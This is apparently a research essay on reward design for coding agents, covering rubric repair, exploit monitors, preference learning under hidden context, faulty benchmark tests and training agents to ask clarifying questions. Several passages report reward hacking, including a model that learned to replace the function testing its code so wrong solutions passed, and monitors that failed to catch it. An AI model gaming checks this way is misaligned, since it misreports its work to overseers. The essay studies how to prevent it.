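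The rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged across nine sets, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. The gains over rubrics written in one go were smaller on the two code sets, from 69.2% to 72.6% and from 69.0% to 71.7%. The first of these sets appears to contain only 73 pairs, so the improvement there is two or three pairs.

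Average accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a poor answer, probably because some repairs addressed faults that no real answer would have.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three small models on general requests, and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% using the best earlier method. Padding answers is a common exploit, so gains that remain after adjusting for length are indirect evidence that the policy exploited the rubrics less. Measuring quality throughout a long run would test this directly.

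This remedy could help with architecture, because an attacker with access to the repository can write a patch that calls write_table for the headings and copies the rest. The repaired criterion might then require all rows to pass through write_table. But the rubric changes only if the judge that confirms the fault can recognise bad design.

### Revising rubrics during training

A policy may also find exploits that no attacker tried. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy's answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a hard requirement. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

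In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric only checked whether the output was a script. The policy returned Python code. The judge added a requirement that the script be a broadcast and not a program.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps and measured how often another model preferred its answers to the reference answers. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general rules against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising late in training and reached 47%.

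This measure somewhat favours CARE, because CARE's criteria came from comparisons with the same kind of reference answer. But CARE also did better on outside benchmarks. On InfoBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, it scored 83.9%, compared with 81.2% for the fixed rubric.

The reference answers were essential. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge had a reference answer and 67.1% when it did not. A version that only repaired exploits scored 82.9% on InfoBench with references. Without them it scored 77.4%, which was worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

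CARE is a promising method for architecture because training tasks from real projects already include a possible reference, the patch that the developers merged. However, new criteria may require the developers' particular design, as agent-written rubrics often did. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the judge base a criterion on a strength of either answer.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

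If a monitor flags an answer as an exploit, training can either penalise the answer or discard it before the update. Suppose it flags B in the original group of four solutions to the export button. A penalty that cuts B's reward to zero gives A and C an advantage of +1 and gives B and D −1. Discarding B gives A and C +0.71 and D −1.41, and the update does not directly make B more or less likely.

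Researchers compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. With no intervention, the trained model used the loophole to pass off wrong solutions in 79% of its evaluation answers. With a perfect monitor, this rate fell to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding, and the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole.

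Imperfect monitors gave less reliable protection. An LLM judge caught about 85% to 95% of exploits during training, but only about half of its verdicts were correct because it also flagged many honest answers. Penalizing flagged answers still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that discarded them learned the exploit. Both methods made the model worse at solving problems. At equal monitor accuracy, discarding did about 2.3 points less damage, probably because a false alarm removes a good answer without pushing the policy away from it.

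The size of the penalty also matters. A correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and a caught exploit lost 3. In one run, a monitor caught 90% of exploits, leaving them with only the 0.5 for format. The other 10% earned the full 3.5. The average reward for an exploit was therefore 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and the exploit spread. A penalty above 3.33 would have brought the average below 0.5.

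For architecture, a penalty makes sense when the detector rarely raises false alarms, which may be true of a narrow check for duplicated functions. Discarding flagged outputs is safer when the judgement about design is vaguer, but it does little to discourage the fault.

### Measuring architecture while training continues

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance declines. On ResearchQA, the ordinary run of the 8B policy peaked at 67.5% around step 200, while the run with dropout finished near 53% at step 600. Saving the ordinary policy at its peak would have worked much better than dropout, but the training judge's scores didn't show where the peak was. Finding it requires an independent measure, which is easy to obtain for medical answers but hard to obtain for software architecture.

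A training team can still afford an expensive measure by using it only occasionally. At SlopCodeBench's prices, it would cost $475 to run 660 follow-up attempts, which is enough to detect a gap the size of CodeThread's. Checking a policy this way every 50 steps over a 600-step run would cost about $5,700. Maintainers could also review a small sample of patches from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint came first.

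Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric provided, and they compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, this signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the signal only measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it could not reveal a design fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

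A program can also test for some architectural faults directly. To check for B's duplication, it could change write_table's column separator, press the export button and see whether the file changes. The file would change in A but not in B. A policy rewarded for passing this test could learn to pass it without improving the design. Using the test only to monitor training would remove that incentive.

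## Can a reward penalise a misread request when the request is ambiguous?

Stronger judges and repaired rubrics make a score harder to exploit, but they cannot supply information missing from both the request and the code. The request for "an export button for the report" is underspecified, meaning that it lacks needed information or fits several different intents. Solution C exports only the visible rows, which is correct if the developer filtered the table on purpose but a misreading if they wanted the whole report.

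### The average over developers

Call the request x, the code y and each possible intent i. Let p(i | x) be the share of developers sending x who have intent i, and let u(y, i) be how useful the code is to them. A reward model that sees only x and y cannot tell these developers apart, so at best it learns the average usefulness:

r(x, y) = Σ p(i | x) × u(y, i), summed over all intents

Suppose 70% of the developers who send this request want every row and 30% want only the visible ones. Code is worth 1 to a developer if it gives them the rows they wanted and 0 otherwise. The average value is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for C. A reward model trained on ratings learns these averages by minimising its squared prediction error. If it scores A at s, its average error is 0.7 × (1 − s)² + 0.3 × s², which is lowest at s = 0.7.

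More ratings of the same kind only make the 70% estimate more precise. Its standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 developers and 0.46 with 10,000. Either way, the reward model scores A higher every time, and A is wrong for 30% of developers.

The size of the majority among developers also doesn't affect training. In a group with two copies of A and two of C, A's advantage is +1 and C's is −1, even if developers split 51 to 49. Favouring A is still the best guess. If developers split 70 to 30, a policy that always writes A satisfies 70% of them, while one that writes A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time satisfies only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

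The reward model needs a different kind of information to do better, such as evidence in the repository. If that evidence raised the probability that the user meant "all rows" to 95%, the reward model would be wrong only 5% of the time.

### What preference pairs leave out

The formula needs a caveat for reward models trained on preference pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what these models learn when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is not part of the model's input. A developer's unstated intent is hidden context, and so is the identity of the person judging if the training data combine many people's choices anonymously.

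Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, assuming unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average usefulness because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The votes therefore go against mentioning the grant, even though low-income students benefit far more from hearing about it than the majority benefits from leaving it out.

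Something similar could happen with the export button. Suppose the policy also writes a solution E, whose button opens a menu offering "all rows" and "visible rows". Every developer gets what they want after an extra click, so E is worth 0.8 to each of them.

| Solution | Worth to the 70% who want all rows | Worth to the 30% who want visible rows | Average usefulness | Average win rate against the other two |
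|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all rows | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 70% |
| C, visible rows | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |
| E, menu | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |

A reward model that learned average usefulness would rank E first, but one trained on preference pairs would rank A first, because the 70% who want all rows would rather not have the menu.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Suppose the majority could manage with only the visible rows, so C is worth 0.7 to them instead of 0. The minority had filtered out confidential rows, so A is still worth nothing to them. C's average is now 0.79, above A's 0.7. But the majority still prefers A to E and E to C, and the minority still has the reverse order, so nobody could detect the change from the votes.

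When disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, it generally doesn't cause this problem, because preference training still ranks answers by average usefulness. Careless reviewing may produce roughly this kind of noise, but disagreement about which rows to export does not, because it affects A and C but not E.

### Treating the request as evidence

A developer's words and tests can also reveal something about what they left unsaid. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, formalised this idea for robots. The robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition. It assumes that the designer was likely to choose a reward that works well in the situations they had in mind:

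P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment)

The constant β measures how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible true reward.

Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid that the robot crosses to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt to grass and writes a reward for training maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer never considered. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the stated reward is no evidence of how the designer values lava, and the robot should remain unsure. It samples several plausible rewards, scores each step of a route by the lowest value any of them gives it, and chooses the route with the highest total.

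In simple versions of the task, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. It also did well when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods struggled when a classifier first sorted each square into a known terrain type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The tests for the export button have the same gap. Their sample report fits on one screen, so passing them is no evidence that the button handles off-screen rows correctly. A scorer using inverse reward design would therefore remain uncertain about how the button should handle longer reports.

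What a developer leaves out can be informative too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method with how people take "some of the apples are red" to imply that not all of them are. Suppose half of developers want all rows and half want only the visible ones. Those who want all rows don't say so 70% of the time, because it seems obvious, and those who want only the visible rows don't say so 30% of the time. If a request mentions neither, the probability that the developer wants all rows is 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%.

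In practice, nobody knows these rates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, restates the problem so that the rewards the designer could have chosen, and the robot's behaviour under each, are known. No such list exists for the requests and tests a developer might have written. The original method also had to solve a planning problem for each reward it considered, and it used only linear rewards.

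### What would reported uncertainty add?

A scorer could output a measure of uncertainty about which reading is right, but this has no effect if training uses only the average score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about planning, where maximising the expected reward is the same as using the mean reward and ignoring the uncertainty around it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its loss for a preference pair is:

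loss = −ln Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) ÷ √(σ_chosen² + σ_rejected²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both versions, the spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so more data won't necessarily reduce it.

The votes on the export button show signs of this disagreement. A beats E in 70% of comparisons, and E beats C in 70%. If each solution had a single Bradley-Terry score, A would then beat C about 84% of the time, but it wins only 70%. A model that can adjust the spread of each solution's score can fit all three figures almost exactly by giving either A or C a wide distribution. Determining whether A, C or both divide developers would require comparisons with other solutions.

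To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people judged half of the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include the criterion. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for a model trained only on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness pairs, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The drop correctly indicated that judgments in the combined data depended on information missing from the model's input.

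They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of pair | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
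| Probabilities for each score, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities for each score, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking each answer by a pessimistic estimate, the score at the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself.

With accurate distributions, the same rule would score A and C at 0 and E at 0.8, so training would favour the menu. That suits this request, but a policy that always avoided the worst case might add options nobody wanted, making programs harder to maintain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a similar drawback in their robot, which avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as lava.

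A more modest use is to leave a group out of training when its scores are widely spread, so that the policy does not learn a doubtful preference. The spread could also indicate when the policy should ask the developer a question, but not which reading the developer had in mind.

### When the grader knows the answer

If a grader has a full specification, a reference patch or hidden tests that cover rows off the screen, it can penalise C. These show what this developer wanted, so the grader no longer has to average over possible developers.

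The policy's input is still only the request. Suppose it trains on many tasks like this one, and the grader uses the right reading each time. A earns 1 on 70% of the tasks and 0 on the other 30%, so its average reward is 0.7, the same as before. In groups split evenly between A and C, A's advantage is +1 on 70% of tasks and −1 on the rest, an average of +0.4. Each reward is now correct, but the policy still learns to write A every time because it cannot distinguish the tasks and can only learn from their average.

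An informed grader gives the policy an incentive to look for evidence. If the repository shows which rows the developer wants, a policy that checks can score 1 on every task instead of averaging 0.7. Asking the developer could also raise its score. But if the repository has no such evidence and the policy can't ask anyone, the grader penalises a reasonable guess that turns out wrong. Over repeated attempts at the same task, the policy may also memorise the expected answer without getting better at interpreting requests.

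### Hidden tests that nobody could infer

This problem is common in hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

The auditors found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems, 59.4% of those they checked. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it.

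In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to read type hints. The developers' own solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The issue doesn't include that name, so a correct solution without it fails before the tests check any behaviour.

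In another 18.8%, the tests required behaviour that the description left out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all of them, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed the issue they had received and failed because of the other two.

Neither of these tests would penalise a misreading if used as a reward. The pyreverse test would penalise a model for an arbitrary choice of name, and the SymPy test would penalise it for doing only what the description asked.

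Careful screening had not removed these faults. OpenAI had identified overly specific tests and underspecified descriptions as faults in 2024, when it created SWE-bench Verified. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems before selecting the 500 in the benchmark.

Some models could pass unfair tests because they had memorised the project's history. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Training on tests like these could reward models for recalling a project's history instead of attending to what its developers want.

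OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, which led to 249 being identified as broken (34.1%). Neither count includes faults that the filter missed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

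The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The best models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are probably due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorisation.

Both audits examined benchmarks, so the rate of unfair tests in training data may differ. But training tasks are often built the same way, from an issue and the tests that developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI notes that developers write such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the issue does not record.

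A training team that finds a hidden test for "all rows" has several choices:

| What the team does | What happens to C | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the test hidden | It earns no reward | To guess the more common reading or look for evidence |
| Removes the test | It earns the full reward | Nothing about which rows to export |
| Keeps the test only if the repository shows which reading is right | It loses reward only where the policy could have known better | To use the available evidence |
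| Adds "all rows" to the request | It earns no reward | To follow a stated requirement |

Keeping the test only where the repository resolves the ambiguity is probably the fairest way to train a policy to infer intent, but someone has to judge each case. OpenAI's agents made similar judgements, using nearby code and project conventions to separate ambiguity that a careful reader could resolve from missing information. The engineers still classed 49 more tasks as broken than the agents' review did, so the boundary is not clear-cut.

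### Putting the missing information in writing

Developers can also write their standing preferences in a file for the agent to read, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. For the export button, one line would be enough: "Exports include every row, whatever is on the screen." The policy and the grader would then have the same information.

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of them. About three-quarters of the instructions gave no reason. Reasons can help an agent handle cases the rule doesn't mention. If an instruction to export every row included the reason, that accountants check totals against the exported rows, an agent adding a "send by email" button could infer that the email should include every row too.

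Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, looked at whether projects with written guidance fare better after adopting coding agents. They used 441 private repositories from 27 companies to develop a scale of how thoroughly a team configures its AI tools. At Level 1, the repository has no such configuration. Level 2 adds files like rules, settings, design documents and coding standards, and higher levels add reusable agents and workflows.

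The results on code quality come from a different sample, 509 open-source repositories that had adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare them with similar projects that had not. The table covers repositories whose first AI tool was an agent.

| Change after adopting agents | No guidance (level 1) | Guidance (level 2 or above) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
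| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines of code added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in repositories with guidance, even though they added more code. Duplication, the fault in solution B, rose almost equally in both groups.

The study does not show that the guidance caused the difference. Only 3.8% of the agent-first repositories with guidance had committed any of it before the month they adopted agents, so for most of them it cannot explain how the first agent-written code turned out. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams may have added guidance because they had problems, which would make it look less effective than it is. But teams that write guidance may also review code more strictly or use better models, which would make it look more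 effective. Across the full sample, repositories with guidance were also busier, with a median of 389 pull requests by the end of November 2025, compared with 87 for those without.

The gap between the two groups is also imprecise. If their estimates are independent, the difference in complexity is about 1.3 times its standard error and the difference in warnings about 0.8 times, so chance could explain either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for further research.

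More importantly for C, they measured properties of the code, not whether agents had understood requests. A file that bans unexplained numbers in the code would put a repository at level 2 without helping an agent decide which rows to export. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) notes that the presence of guidance does not establish its quality. Guidance can also go out of date. In the company repositories, teams never changed 73.8% of the configuration files after committing them, although Zarzycki found that four in five sets of instructions in popular open-source projects had later edits.

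Controlled tests of guidance files give mixed results. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one evaluation found higher costs without a clear gain in success. Others found higher success, shorter running times or no measurable difference in correctness. These tests mostly measure whether agents complete benchmark tasks, where a missing preference may not matter.

Agents also do not always follow the rules they are given. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment with ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. A reward could fairly penalise the remaining violations, because the policy had been given the rule and did not have to infer it.

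## Can training teach a model to ask before it writes code?

A guidance file only covers questions the developer anticipated. When another question comes up, the agent can ask, "Should the file include every row, or only the visible ones?" Once the developer answers, a scorer no longer has to average over developers who want different things.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities p and 1 − p. The right program is worth 1 to the developer, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs c in time and attention. An agent that guesses should choose the likelier reading, which is worth max(p, 1 − p) on average. An agent that asks gets the right reading but pays for the question, so asking is better when:

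1 − c > max(p, 1 − p)

Suppose c, the penalty for asking, is 0.1. If 70% of developers want every row, guessing is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.9. If the project's other export buttons raise that probability to 95%, guessing is worth 0.95, which is 0.05 more than asking. The agent should therefore read the repository before deciding whether to ask.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for agents that work for long periods with little supervision. It lists three drawbacks of asking: interrupting the person, holding up the work until a reply arrives, and losing the person's trust by asking too much.

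The formula assumes that the developer can answer. If they can answer only with probability a, and the agent otherwise uses the more likely reading, then for p of at least 0.5, asking is worthwhile when a × (1 − p) > c. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the developer must be able to answer more than a third of the time. The formula also treats a wrong program as useless but harmless. If a wrong program were worth −1 instead, guessing with a 95% chance of being right would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, the same as asking.

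### Why the usual reward discourages questions

The table compares four ways of scoring an attempt that asks about the rows. Under all four, guessing earns an average of 0.70 when p is 0.7 and 0.95 when p is 0.95.

| How training scores the attempt | Score for asking | What the policy should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Finished code only, and nobody replies | 0 | Never to ask |
| Finished code only, after a simulated developer replies | 1.0 | To ask in both cases |
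| Finished code after a reply, plus a flat bonus of 0.2 | 1.2 | To ask even when the request is clear |
| Finished code after a reply, minus a cost of 0.1 | 0.9 | To ask at 0.7 and guess at 0.95 |

In most training for code, as in the first row, a question scores the same as a crash because it produces no program. Adding a simulated developer removes this penalty, but training can only reinforce questions that the policy already sometimes generates.

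A flat bonus has the opposite fault, because it rewards unnecessary questions. On a request with only one reading, asking first earns 1.2 and writing the code straight away earns 1. The bonus also rewards questions that produce no information. If the policy asks "Can you tell me more?", learns nothing and then guesses, it earns 0.9 on average at p = 0.7, compared with 0.7 for guessing without asking.

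Subtracting a penalty for each question gives the right average rewards, but the group-relative advantage can still make training favour the wrong choice. Suppose two attempts in a group guess "all rows", two ask, and the same simulated developer judges all four. If the developer wants all rows, the guesses earn 1 and the questions earn 0.9, so the normalised advantages are +1 for guessing and −1 for asking. If the developer wants only the visible rows, the guesses earn 0 and the signs reverse. If 70% of developers want all rows, guessing has an average advantage of +0.4. Training would then favour guessing, although asking has the higher average reward (0.9 against 0.7).

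Dividing by the standard deviation gives a loss of 0.1 the same weight as a loss of 0.9. *ExecCritic* leaves out this step. Without it, guessing has an average advantage of −0.10 and asking has an average advantage of +0.10.

### Which missing information matters?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to write questions about software issues. They started with 112 SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had rated as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories.

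One experiment tested which kinds of information matter most by having GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified three times, removing different kinds of information. A coding agent then attempted 700 of the rewritten issues and solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues fitted models that predict success from the categories present in an issue. They used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the categories. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to combinations of the others. They used these values as the weights in their reward. The last two columns show how GPT-5 and the trained model later divided their questions among the categories.

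| Missing information | Share of the 112 issues | Weight | GPT-5's questions | Trained model's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong (error information) | 65% or 33% | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 37% | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and environment | 3% | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the problem | 12% | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 33% or 65% | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
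| External references | 15% | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The paper's table and text swap the shares for error information and expected behaviour, so it is unclear which is missing more often. The ranking of the weights is also tentative because their confidence intervals overlap.

### Which questions can users answer?

A question about important information is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the shortened issues, then used GPT-5 to sort the questions. A question counted as answerable if only the full issue contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already contained it, and unanswerable if neither version did.

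Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could observe, copy or run. For example, a user can share a stack trace but usually can't give the middleware execution order. Asking for a ten-line script that shows the problem works better than asking for a description of the whole architecture. As lists of questions grew longer, a smaller share of the questions were answerable, and success levelled off.

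This definition has a serious weakness for faults like C. If the original author never wrote down which rows they wanted, the question "all rows or visible rows?" counts as unanswerable, even though the developer could answer it in two words.

### A reward with four stages

The trained model, CLARITI, is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It first imitated 3,000 examples of good questions, but still asked about details already in the issue and relied on generic templates. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues, with a language model scoring each set of questions in four stages:

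1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the issue.
2. Diversity is the share of questions that do not closely resemble others, including questions about other issues.
3. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the full issue.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the questions' categories.

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

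A set that scores below 0.5 in either of the first two stages receives no reward. The order matters because redundant questions are easy to answer, so without the first stage the model could score well by asking for facts it already had.

Suppose the full request for the export button states both the rows and the developer's browser, and the shortened version omits both. A single question about the rows earns a reward of ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.105) = 0.776. A single question about the browser earns 0.791, because version information has a higher weight. The weights reflect what helps on average across many issues, so the wrong question for a particular issue can earn the higher reward.

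The formula also doesn't penalize additional questions. One good question and five equally good ones earn the same reward, so the model learns to ask fewer only if extra questions lower the average quality. The scorer checks questions for redundancy against the issue but not the repository, so the model can get a full score for asking a person something it could have found in the code.

### Did the trained model ask better questions?

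The test used 250 shortened issues. GPT-5 played the user and took its answers from the full issue. The same coding agent then attempted every issue, so only the questions differed.

| Who asks | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

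CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions and reached 88% of the success rate achieved with the full issue. The agent reached 54% of that rate without asking anything, so the 88% figure makes the gain from asking look larger than it is. CLARITI's questions closed 75% of the gap between asking nothing and having the full issue, and GPT-5's closed 69%, a difference of three issues.

One example is an issue about unwanted spaces in Sphinx's PDF output. CLARITI generated requests for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal spacing, which a user is unlikely to know.

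Still, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, or about 1.1 per issue. GPT-5's share was almost the same, but it asked more questions, so about 1.9 per issue were answerable. CLARITI therefore did as well as GPT-5 with fewer answerable questions.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also retrained the model without individual stages. Success fell to 32.0% without relevance and 24.4% without answerability. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. However, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. A similar share of GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable, and they led to 29.6% success. The imitation-only version had a higher share, 38.2%, but only 24.2% success. Answerability as measured here therefore explains little of the difference in success. Repeating the training runs would show how much of that difference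 is due to chance.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

CLARITI's reward focuses mainly on what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) adds a reward for deciding whether to ask at all. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about tables and text. In one example, a user asks for an amount that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019.

The reward for how to ask is an information gain. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

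information gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3. Suppose we applied the same idea to the export button, and the reply raised the probability of the right reading to 0.9. If that reading was "visible rows", which started at 0.3, the gain is ln 3 = 1.10 and the reward is 0.33. If it was "all rows", which started at 0.7, the reward is 0.08. The reward is zero for a vague question that brings no new information.

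The reward for when to ask depends on a label that marks each query as ambiguous or clear:

| Query | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Unlike a flat bonus, this reward penalises needless questions, but it still favours asking. If the model assigns probability q to a query being ambiguous, the expected reward is 0.6q − 0.3 for asking and −0.3q for not asking. Asking is therefore better rewarded whenever q exceeds one-third, however much the question inconveniences the user.

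Li, Wu and Meng tested each part on 1,952 financial queries with a 7-billion-parameter model. The answer score measures how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
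| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The first row supports the argument about incentives. The policy could have improved its answers by asking questions, and a simulated user was available to reply, but it rarely asked. Before reinforcement learning, it had imitated example conversations that included clarifying questions, yet it never asked one in the test.

The last row shows that the trained model also asks about clear queries. About 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, the fully trained model would ask for clarification on about 36% of all queries, and about six in ten of those would be clear. It asked far less often on two general-knowledge benchmarks, in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases.

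CIGAsk would need changes before it could train coding agents. The probability of a short answer like "73,260" is easy to define, but a correct program can take many forms. Measuring the probability of one reference program would favour its author's wording, as similarity rewards do. Training requests would also need ambiguity labels, and a request that is ambiguous on its own may be clear to someone who has read the repository.

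### What do current agents do when something is missing?

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered 750 short programming problems by removing the goal or a technical requirement, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.02% of problems with the ambiguity resolved, but 8.94% without clarification. Problems with vague terms were the hardest, at 6.71%. The gap between the scores with and without clarification is an upper limit on what a model could gain by asking questions, since the clarified version supplied the missing information directly.

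Eleven agents were also tested in conversations with a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements, in an average of 1.5 turns each, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% in 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to ask its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder often identified a second gap only after the user had answered its question about the first. The instructions encouraged all the agents to ask, so these scores measure how well they ask, not whether they would ask unprompted.

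*LHAW* lets the agent decide whether to ask. Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks that agents could normally solve, then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. The table covers 100 altered tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
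| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

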